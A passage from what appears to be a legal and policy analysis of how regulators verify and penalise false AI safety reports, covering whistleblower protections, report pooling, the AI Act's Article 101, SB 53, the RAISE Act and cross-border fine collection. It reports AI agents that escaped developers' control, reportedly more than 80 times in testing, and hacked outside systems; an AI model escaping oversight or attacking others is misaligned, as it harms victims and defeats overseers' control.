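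These databases are better for finding omissions than causes, because they depend largely on public information. An official can compare a developer's incident reports with the public list and ask about anything missing. But Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public information excludes sensitive records such as an agent's written reasoning. They recommend that developers keep such records and give them to investigators on request.

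Victims have their own evidence. Hugging Face and RubyGems both noticed trouble before OpenAI acknowledged its agents' part in it, and their logs could show when the trouble began, independently of what OpenAI later reported.

EU governments already collect some of this evidence. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, many important businesses must warn a national authority within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. If the AI Office could search those warnings, it could look for attacks that match a developer's known tests. But most victims won't know whose model attacked them, and an episode like the one on the German wiki may have no victim who notices it. Outside researchers could find the wiki episode because the agents had left their posts on a public website.

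### What the company told someone else

A company that reports to several authorities has to keep its accounts consistent. If OpenAI gave California one start date for an incident and the AI Office another, either authority could find the difference by comparing the reports. But matching reports aren't independent evidence, since a company can repeat the same mistake in both.

Financial filings are especially useful because companies write them for investors, who want different things than safety regulators do. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the filing breaks down an $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Officials could compare this with the figures on computing allocation that Anthropic published in *Measurements for understanding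 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

They would have to check that the definitions match. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, more than the filing gives for the previous six months. Anthropic has been growing very fast, but the third-quarter figure covers infrastructure as well as compute, so some of the difference may come from what each figure includes.

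Spending also isn't enough to determine the size of any one training run. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s at 40% utilisation would cost about $70 million, less than 1% of the half-year bill, so the company could have carried out several such runs or none.

### Insiders who report from outside the EU

The most direct way to learn of an unreported test result is from someone who saw it. A Ranbaxy manager led American regulators to records they had missed for years, and OpenAI employees told Reuters of pressure to keep quiet about the wiki.

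Since November 2025 the AI Office has offered a secure online tool for whistleblowers. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to write in any official EU language, stay anonymous and exchange messages with officials through a protected inbox. These exchanges may matter more than the original tip, because they can draw out specific details. If an insider can name an abandoned test and the month it ran, officials can formally request its log, and the company will find it harder to answer vaguely.

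How well the law protects insiders depends on where they work. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and former staff, and it overrides non-disclosure agreements where the person reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Whistleblowers can be of any nationality, but the directive takes effect through the laws and courts of member states. An employee of OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary could use it to challenge a dismissal, but a researcher in San Francisco probably couldn't, because an American court would apply American law.

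California's SB 53 only partly protects that researcher. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to act. The list doesn't include foreign authorities. California's general whistleblower law also covers other employees, but it concerns breaches of American law, so a breach of the AI Act alone wouldn't qualify.

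Sending documents is riskier than describing them. American trade secrets law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official in order to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't mention foreign officials. An engineer who sends a test log to the EU's AI Office could therefore face a lawsuit that they would avoid by sending it to California officials. Telling the AI Office which log to ask for is probably safer, though it might still break a confidentiality agreement. A Chinese engineer would be at greater risk under China's Data Security Law.

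Non-disclosure agreements can discourage even lawful reports, because employees may not know which clauses a court would enforce. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after the press exposed it. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects, but this ban does not cover reports to foreign authorities either.

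The US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme shows that people will report to a foreign government even with little legal protection. The agency accepts tips from anywhere and pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties over $1 million. In the programme's early years, roughly one tip in ten came from outside the United States. In 2014 the agency awarded more than $30 million to someone living abroad. That year, a US appeals court ruled that the programme's protection against retaliation didn't cover Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer who had worked for Siemens in China.

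The reward money probably explains part of that willingness, and the AI Office offers none. The share of foreign tips also doesn't show how many were accurate. An insider may hold a grudge, or may have seen a frightening result but not the later test that explained it. Officials should use tips mainly to decide which records to request.

### What only the developer knows

In Denmark, third parties reported nearly all income, so taxpayers could hide little of it. AI is closer to the opposite case, because developers alone hold much of the relevant information. Outsiders can estimate a developer's computing power and test its released models, but they can't see unreported internal tests for dangerous capabilities, near misses contained within the company, or the arguments that persuaded managers to release a model.

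Giving outsiders access doesn't always get this information to a foreign authority. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted, which is much better than publishing nothing. But an official in Brussels who reads the public version has to trust METR's judgement of the missing evidence, though she could ask Anthropic for the full text.

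### How governments could pool reports

Officials in different countries could learn more by comparing what developers have told them, but most of it is confidential. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with a foreign regulator if they have an adequate confidentiality agreement. California can share SB 53 incident reports with the federal government and other state bodies, but the law doesn't list foreign authorities as recipients.

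The simplest solution is for the AI Office, CAISI and UK AISI to each ask developers for consent to compare reports about the same model or incident. A developer could refuse, but only openly, and an honest developer has fairly little to lose if the recipients keep the reports secure.

Without consent, authorities could still make a more limited comparison. Each could fill in the same short form for an incident, giving the start date, the date staff first knew, the models involved and the number of organisations affected. A neutral intermediary would then tell them only which answers differed. If the AI Office had 20 July as the date staff first knew and California had 27 June, both would know to ask the developer again, without seeing each other's reports. Even this could reveal something confidential, such as the existence of a second report, so the authorities would need a legal basis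 for it.

Digital fingerprints could show whether two authorities had received the same test log, but they don't keep short answers secret. There are only 365 possible dates in a year, so anyone who received the fingerprint of a date could compute the fingerprints of all 365 and find the match. Fingerprints also work badly for whole reports, because companies tailor reports to each authority's format, which changes the fingerprint even when the facts are the same.

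A mismatch would be a reason to ask questions but wouldn't prove deception. An honest developer could give the Californian and EU authorities different dates because their deadlines run from different events. Pooling is least likely to work for classified findings, which the home government may want to keep secret.

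## Liability for false or misleading statements

An insider's tip or two conflicting reports may convince officials that a developer misled them, but punishing the developer is harder. Under most laws, the authority must show that a statement was false or that it misled readers by leaving something out. The error or omission must usually be material, meaning important enough to affect a reasonable reader's decision. Laws differ most on how much fault they require. Some punish only deliberate lies, others also punish negligence (a failure to take reasonable care), and a few punish any error.

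In the earlier example, a developer's model succeeded at the two hardest of ten cyberattack tests. If the developer writes that the model failed all ten, the statement is false. If it writes only that the model failed eight tests, the statement is true but is a half-truth, because readers will assume there were no other tests. If it writes nothing about cyberattacks, it can't be punished for its silence unless a law or an official required a statement. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue under the main anti-fraud rule in securities law over half-truths but not over pure silence.

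### Forecasts, judgements and selective results

Many important statements in a safety report are predictions or opinions. Suppose a developer writes in March that it expects its safeguards to withstand skilled attackers for a year, and somebody breaks them in May. The prediction was wrong, but that alone doesn't make it a false statement. The authority would have to show that the developer didn't believe it in March or had no reasonable basis for it. American securities law goes further and protects many forecasts that come with specific warnings, though not those made in a company's initial public offering.

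Opinions are also hard to call false. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. By that test, "we judge the remaining risk acceptable" could be misleading if the company's own safety team had concluded the opposite and the report didn't mention it. But proving this would require finding out what the safety team concluded. Under OpenAI's governance framework, deciding whether a model has reached a risk threshold involves "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This probably describes how experts decide, but an outsider would struggle to show that any particular conclusion was false.

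Selective reporting of test results can mislead even though each published figure is true. If a developer runs a test five times and publishes only the one reassuring score, the authority has to show that readers would take that score as typical. The developer may reply, sometimes correctly, that the other four runs had a faulty setup.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called the wording of its safety policy ambiguous. A court would similarly have to decide what the policy meant before it could decide whether OpenAI had misdescribed its compliance.

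### Questions that leave less room

An authority can avoid much of this argument by deciding in advance what the developer must state.

| What a developer might choose to write | A question with an answer that is easier to judge |
|---|---|
| "We tested the model extensively for hacking ability" | List every run of these tests since 1 June, including abandoned runs, with its score |
| "We consider the remaining risk acceptable" | Did anyone on the safety team object in writing? Attach the objection |
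| "Our safeguards are robust" | How many of these 500 requests did the released version answer? |
| "We responded promptly" | On what date did any employee first record the event? |

California's SB 53 is mostly looser. Before releasing a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Every summary omits something, so officials would struggle to show that one was misleading because it left out a single bad test. The rule on redactions is stricter. A company that redacts part of a published document must describe and justify the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Officials who later obtain the full text can check whether the description was honest.

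Requiring a named officer to certify a report helps when knowledge is scattered across a company, as it was at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their financial reports. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the act was wilful. The penalty gives officers a reason to demand written assurances from their staff, which investigators can read later. Signing alone probably does little. A 2012 paper claimed that people report more honestly if they sign at the top of a form instead of the bottom, but its authors couldn't reproduce the effect in 2020, and the journal retracted it in 2021 amid evidence of fabricated data. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an officer's certification.

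Under a duty to correct, the authority has to prove when the company learned of an error in its report and what it did next, rather than what it knew when it wrote the report. The RAISE Act could have imposed such a duty but made amendments optional. A developer that learns more after its first incident report "may file an amended report", according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

### The EU, California and New York rules

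Under European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage produces the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can impose the fine for:

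- breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models
- ignoring a formal request for information, or supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information"
- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission requested
- refusing access to a model for an evaluation

The article doesn't require the false information to be material, but fines must be proportionate, so a trivial error should bring only a small fine. The Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The version of the Act in force since July 2026 includes that year's amendments, which left the article unchanged. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* explains that a separate article sets a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that misinform national authorities.

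The clause on misleading information may not cover a Model Report that nobody specifically requested. Because the clause begins with formal requests, a company could argue that the rest applies only to answers to those requests. The Commission could then try to treat a false Model Report as a breach of the Act's main duties. Officials can avoid this argument by repeating their most important questions in a formal request.

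SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers, which the law defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million, from making such statements about how they implement or comply with their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

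The penalty under SB 53 is up to $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can seek it, and only from large developers, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk therefore breaks the law but faces no penalty under it.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as relying on companies to disclose evidence about their risks and on government bodies to verify it. Since the law gives officials no right to test a model, they must depend heavily on the threat of penalties to deter companies from lying.

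Legislators weakened both state laws before they were final. A California Assembly analysis lists the good-faith exemption and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the changes to SB 53. New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

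New York's ban on false or misleading statements became easier to enforce in one respect. The National Law Review described an earlier version as covering only statements and omissions that a developer "knowingly" made false or misleading. The final version, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, drops "knowingly" and adopts California's ban and exemption, but no longer mentions omissions. It also clarifies that the 72-hour period for reporting an incident can start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so a developer can't safely wait for its own formal conclusion.

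European penalties can be far larger than American ones. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine under Article 101 is €1.5 billion, while California's $1 million penalty would be about 0.002% of turnover. In the earlier example of a developer with a 20% chance of discovery, the fine and the lost trust together had to exceed €800 million before honest reporting became the better choice. The maximum fine under Article 101 could exceed that amount by itself if the developer's turnover was above about €27 billion. California would need to prove hundreds of violations to reach the same amount.

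### The first cases

By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine under Article 101. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that companies filing incident reports must be "quite precise and accurate about the measures you are aiming to take", according to The Next Web. But a description of planned measures is a statement of intention, so the Commission would have trouble proving it false unless the company never meant to carry them out.

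California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the breach, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. A court can use logs and staff records to settle the factual question of whether anyone was watching, which is much easier than deciding whether a risk was acceptable.

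The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. One reason may be money. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation, so a statement that misled a million customers could in theory cost $2.5 billion. SB 53 also didn't cover the breach itself, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

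The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations, but the AI Office can already compare that figure with whatever OpenAI told it.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over the safety of ChatGPT. The suit includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

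### When the deceived government is foreign

An American developer that lies to CAISI risks a criminal charge. The main US false-statements law punishes anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement, or conceals a material fact by a trick or scheme, in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. The law doesn't protect foreign governments, so a lie told only to the AI Office would not break it.

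US wire fraud law can protect a foreign state only against schemes to take its property. In *Pasquantino v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of men who smuggled liquor from the United States into Canada to avoid Canadian taxes. The Court held, by five votes to four, that Canada's right to the tax was property and that the men had used American phone lines in a scheme to deprive Canada of it.

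A developer that lies to a regulator about a safety test usually deprives the regulator of information and control, which probably aren't property under the US mail and wire fraud statutes. The Supreme Court held in *Cleveland v. United States* (2000) that a state's power to grant a gambling licence wasn't property. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), it rejected the theory that depriving someone of valuable economic information is enough for wire fraud. Prosecutors would have a much better case if a developer lied about safety to sell its model to a foreign ministry, because the developer would be lying to get the ministry's money. They would also have to be willing to bring the case on another government's behalf.

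Securities law protects investors, so it helps a foreign regulator only indirectly. A false Model Report that stays confidential can't mislead the market. But investors could sue if the company told them it complied with the AI Act while knowing that its report was false, and if that lie was material and cost them money. This liability matters more as AI developers sell shares to the public.

California's SB 53 may come closest to covering false statements made to foreign governments. Its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk doesn't specify an audience, so it could apply to a report sent from San Francisco to Brussels. No court has decided this, and European officials would have to persuade the state's attorney general to sue.

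### What regulators have charged for false information

Foreign authorities have usually punished false statements under their own laws. The fines below are well documented, and the turnover figures are approximate.

| Company and authority | What was wrong | Fine | Turnover used for comparison | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, European Commission, 2017 | Said it couldn't reliably match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically | €110 million | €25 billion (2016) | 0.44% |
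| General Electric, European Commission, 2019 | Denied developing an offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing one | €52 million | €103 billion (2018) | 0.05% |
| Sigma-Aldrich, European Commission, 2021 | Didn't disclose a research project related to a business it had to sell | €7.5 million | €2.1 billion (2014, before its takeover) | 0.36% |
| TikTok, Ofcom (UK), 2024 | Gave inaccurate data on the use of its parental controls | £1.875 million | $4.6 billion (UK and Europe, 2023) | 0.05% |

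The three Commission cases arose from merger reviews, where the maximum fine for this offence is 1% of turnover. The Facebook case is the most relevant to AI developers because it concerned a claim about what was technically possible. In 2014, Facebook said in both the merger form and a reply to a request for information that it could not reliably match WhatsApp users' accounts with their Facebook accounts. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that the matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. The Commission didn't need to prove a deliberate lie, because negligence was enough to establish the offence.

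The form and the written request gave the Commission definite statements to compare with the facts, but it learned they were wrong only through events outside its control. Facebook exposed its error by changing its product, and a third party told the Commission that General Electric was offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine. TikTok told Ofcom about its mistake three months after supplying the data, but took nearly four more months to provide accurate figures. By then Ofcom had removed the affected details from a report on child safety.

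A developer with a turnover of €50 billion would pay about €25 million if the Commission fined it at General Electric's rate, and €220 million at Facebook's. Both figures are far below the €800 million in the earlier example. The AI Act's higher ceiling allows larger fines, but companies will reasonably judge the risk by the fines the Commission actually imposes.

Ranbaxy paid far more in proportion to its size. Its $150 million criminal fine and forfeiture came to 6–7% of its annual sales of about $2.3 billion. That case involved years of false data about medicines that patients were taking, so it is a better guide to penalties in the worst cases than to the penalty for an inaccurate answer on a form.

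### Whether liability makes companies say less

Suppose an engineer wants to write that a safeguard has perhaps a 10% chance of failing within six months. The company's lawyer thinks there is a 2% chance that this sentence will lead to a case costing €100 million. Keeping the sentence would cost the company €2 million on average and deleting it would cost nothing, so the lawyer deletes it, and officials lose the most useful sentence in the report. California's use of OpenAI's own admission to the state in a lawsuit against the company will have made such lawyers more cautious.

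Evidence from financial reporting is mixed on whether the risk of lawsuits encourages disclosure. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) studied 827 American companies that shareholders had sued over their disclosures, and found that the companies disclosed less afterwards. But Joel Houston and colleagues (2019) studied legal changes that made such suits easier or harder to win, and found that companies issued more earnings forecasts when the risk of a suit rose. Being sued may lead a company to disclose less even if the general threat of a suit encourages disclosure. Neither result transfers easily to AI, because regulators can't respond to a company's silence by selling its shares, as investors do.

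A safe harbour is one way to protect the engineer's statement. SB 53's exemption should cover an honest estimate based on reasonable evidence, even if the safeguard fails the next week. But dishonest companies will claim the exemption too, and without the underlying records, officials abroad may find it hard to show that a claim was unreasonable. A narrower safe harbour could protect only estimates that the company published together with the supporting evidence and its main doubts.

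Authorities can also reduce fines for prompt correction. They might waive the fine if a company corrects an error within ten days of discovering it and before anyone asks, and halve it if the company takes a month. The waiver shouldn't cover deliberate lies, or a developer could file a flattering report, launch its model and then correct the report without being fined. Article 101 has no explicit discount for correction, but the Commission must consider how long an infringement lasted, so a quick correction should lower the fine. Ofcom reduced TikTok's fine by 25%, though this was for accepting Ofcom's findings and settling the case.

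Neither measure helps if developers can stay silent without penalty. In a LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one participant argued that penalties for false statements do more good than harm as long as companies must say something sufficiently detailed about catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires such detail for new models but much less for incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026.

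The AI Office can already do this with a formal request. Under Article 101, a developer that ignores the request faces the same maximum fine as one that answers falsely. If officials ask for the developer's own estimate of how likely a safeguard is to fail, its lawyer can no longer delete the engineer's sentence without risking a fine.

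## Collecting penalties from a developer in another country

A fine deters a developer only if the developer expects to pay it. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of discovery, honesty was more profitable only if the fine and the lost trust together exceeded €800 million. If the lost trust is worth €50 million, the fine must exceed €750 million. If the developer thinks the authority has only a 25% chance of collecting the fine, it must exceed €3 billion.

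### From decision to payment

An authority first needs jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the company. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The authority must then deliver its documents in a way the courts will accept, and the company may dispute whether it has done so. When Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, wrote to the American web forum 4chan, the forum's lawyers argued that such demands had to go through a legal assistance treaty.

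After a hearing, the authority decides on the fine and the company can appeal. If the company still doesn't pay, the authority has to find assets to seize.

The EU treaties make collection fairly easy inside the EU. A Commission fine is enforceable in every member state once a national official has confirmed that the decision is authentic, and an appeal doesn't automatically suspend enforcement. In competition cases, companies that appeal either pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. Intel paid a €1.06 billion fine in 2009 and got the money back in 2022, after a court annulled the decision.

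National regulators can find it much harder to collect fines. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but has received barely €20 million, or 0.4%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish law requires a court to confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and the largest companies usually appeal. Google, which the Commission fined €403 million in September 2026 (Euronews, *Another Big Tech fine*, 2026), has plenty of assets in Ireland, so the Commission will probably collect if it wins in court. But a fine that isn't paid until 2031 may do little to deter a developer who is deciding today whether to mislead an official.

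### Why American and Chinese courts won't collect a European fine

Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties or taxes. The best-known American statement of the rule on penalties, *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), concerns a false report. Attrill, a director of a New York company, signed a certificate falsely stating that investors had paid in all its capital. New York law made directors who did this personally liable for the company's debts. Huntington, a creditor, won a judgment in New York and tried to collect it in Maryland, but the Maryland courts refused because they considered the New York law penal.

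The US Supreme Court sided with Huntington, holding that a law is penal in this sense if it punishes an offence against the public, but not if it compensates a person harmed by the offence. A fine payable to the European Commission is penal under that test. Most American states also have statutes on foreign money judgments that expressly exclude fines and taxes. Chinese courts can recognise foreign court judgments under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, but a Commission decision isn't a court judgment and no treaty covers it.

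The distinction favors private claims. If a European bank lost money by relying on a developer's false safety claims and won damages in Frankfurt, it would have a better chance of collecting in California than the Commission would. But private claims do little to deter false statements in confidential Model Reports, because no customer reads them.

A public buyer could use contract law in a similar way. Suppose a ministry's contract requires the developer to pay €20 million if its safety statements prove false, and requires disputes to go to arbitration. The United States and China are both parties to the 1958 New York Convention, which obliges their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. The sum would have to be a reasonable estimate of the ministry's loss, since American courts don't enforce contractual penalties either.

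### Three kinds of developer

| Position | Example | What the Commission could seize | What it could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| European subsidiary and revenue | OpenAI, Google | Bank accounts, property, money that customers owe | Restrict or withdraw the model |
| Users in the EU but no assets there | DeepSeek | Probably nothing | Press app stores and internet providers to block the service |
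| Downloadable weights only | Z.ai comes close with GLM-5.2, though it also sells access | Little or nothing | Ask hosting platforms to remove the files |

Even in the easiest case, the Commission has to fine the right company. OpenAI Ireland Limited and its American parent are separate legal persons, and Article 101 provides for fining the provider. If the Commission addressed its decision only to the parent, it might be unable to collect from the Irish company. It could probably avoid this problem by addressing the decision to both companies, as it often does in competition cases.

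Italy had no assets to seize when it tried to enforce data protection rules against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the company how it used personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still reach the website.

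An authority has even less control over weights that people have already downloaded. Hugging Face could delete a model's page, but thousands of copies would remain on other people's computers. The developer has little European revenue to lose, and a ban would mostly hurt European companies that had built products on the model.

### The authorised representative

Article 54 of the AI Act requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts a general-purpose model on the market. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The representative must check that the developer has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answer the AI Office's reasoned requests. The AI Office can write to the representative instead of the developer, which should settle most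 disputes about whether documents arrived.

The representative doesn't have to pay the developer's fine. Article 101 covers only providers, so the AI Office can't use it to fine a representative that passed on a false report or neglected its own duties. EU law is stricter elsewhere. Member states can fine the representatives of companies that make high-risk AI systems for the representatives' own failings, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, lets authorities hold a foreign platform's representative liable for breaches of that law. The EU could copy the DSA rule, but a representative may be a small firm with no money to pay a fine, so a deposit or bank guarantee would be worth more.

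The representative may be more useful as a source of information. If it has reason to think the developer is breaching its duties, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. But it sees only what the developer shows it, and it loses a client if it reports a breach.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search engine for them, mainly to police. According to DAC Beachcroft, it has no presence in the UK and no British police clients. European data protection authorities have fined it about €96 million in total, and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has fined it another £7.5 million.

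| Authority | Penalty | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France, 2022 | €20 million | Another €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order; no known payment |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | Clearview called the decision unenforceable and did not contest it in time |
| UK, 2022 | £7.5 million | Still under appeal |

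Clearview has contested the British fine for more than four years. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the company's work for foreign police put it outside British data protection law. On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed this, finding for the ICO on three of its four grounds. *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) describes the case as being about the reach of data protection law and didn't settle whether Clearview had broken that law. In December the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

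The Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal against First-tier Tribunal* explains that if the ICO wins again, the lower tribunal must still hear Clearview's arguments about the substance of the case. Until then, the ICO would not face the problem of collecting from a company with nothing in Britain.

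*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview told the court an order to delete data could end its business. That is a strange argument for a company that plans to ignore the order. It may be only a litigation tactic, or Clearview may fear that courts and customers elsewhere would take a final British judgment seriously.

American courts had less trouble reaching the company. In March 2025 a federal judge in Illinois approved a settlement with people whose faces were in the database. Clearview couldn't afford a large cash payment, so it gave them a claim to 23% of the company, worth an estimated $52 million. At that valuation, the European fines equal nearly half the company's value, so Clearview might be unable to pay them in full even if American courts were willing to help collect them. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, calls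 the case a test of Europe's tools for enforcing data protection rights and says it is going badly.

### Ofcom and 4chan

The dispute between Ofcom and 4chan is closer to AI reporting because it began with a request for information. In April 2025 Ofcom demanded 4chan's assessment of the risk that users would see illegal content, and later asked for its worldwide revenue. 4chan answered neither. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records a fine of £20,000 that October, plus £100 a day. The daily penalty reached its cap of £6,000, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026).

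In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000, mostly for having no age checks, and further daily penalties could add £48,000. When Ofcom asked for the money again, 4chan's lawyer Preston Byrne replied with an AI-generated hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026 because American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from being sued. Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, quotes him as saying the forums wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". Contreras did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the forums' right to free speech. But he noted that they could raise that argument if Ofcom tried to collect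 penalties in the United States, and that American courts don't have to enforce foreign penal judgments.

Ofcom won the case but is probably no closer to being paid. In October its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, at some point "we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne (2026), who is not a neutral source, quotes her in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, relays a report of the same hearing, according to which companies had paid two of the eleven fines Ofcom had imposed under the Online Safety Act. Four of the fined sites had blocked British users and three had changed nothing.

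Information requests have gone much better. By April 2026 Ofcom had sent 197 of them to businesses with American addresses, and almost all had complied, according to Rep. Warren Davidson's office (2026). Byrne says that only four American sites refused, all of them his clients. Both men want to show that foreign regulators intimidate Americans, so they have a reason to overstate compliance. But even if the figure is only roughly right, it suggests that most companies will answer a foreign regulator that might never collect a fine from them. Answering may be easier than arguing, and many want to keep their British users. The figure doesn't show whether the answers were true.

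A penalty can also change a company's conduct before anyone collects it. One pornography provider had introduced age checks by the time Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000 in September, including £30,000 for ignoring an information request. Companies with more to lose in Britain challenge Ofcom in British courts. Meta, TikTok and X contested its demands for data on how many users had seen harmful content, and lost in the High Court in October (*Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety*, The Straits Times, 2026).

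Taylor Wessing's *4chan and KiwiFarms plead the First the Fourth and the Fifth Amendments* (2025) warned that a victory for the forums could create two tiers, with large platforms bound by British law and small foreign ones free of it. The forums lost, but a similar divide exists anyway. Most frontier developers would be bound, like the large platforms, because they want European customers.

### American bills against foreign penalties

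Several bills in the United States would prohibit courts from enforcing foreign fines, which courts are already reluctant to do. Wyoming's House of Representatives passed the first version of the GRANITE Act, according to ITIF's *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* (2026), and West Virginia legislators introduced *Senate Bill 923* (2026) in February. R Street Institute's *What Congress Can Learn From the GRANITE Act* points out that a state can tell its own courts not to enforce a foreign fine but can't remove a foreign government's immunity under federal law.

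A federal GRANITE Act, which was before the House and Senate in October 2026, would bar all American courts from enforcing judgments, fines or orders under a "foreign censorship law". It would also let the targets of these actions sue the foreign authority, though Alexandersson (2026), in *GRANITE ACT*, says the targets couldn't win damages. The HOMEFRONT Act, which Davidson introduced on 8 September, would also forbid the US government to help with foreign investigations under such laws or to extradite people for breaking them.

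These bills are about online speech, but they might apply to AI reports. According to R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans*, the federal act's definition includes laws that force disclosures in ways that would chill expression and violate the First Amendment if an American government did the same. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech. A developer could compare a Model Report to that requirement. The comparison seems weak for test results, which are factual and go to a regulator in confidence, but stronger for questions about how a developer decides what its model may say.

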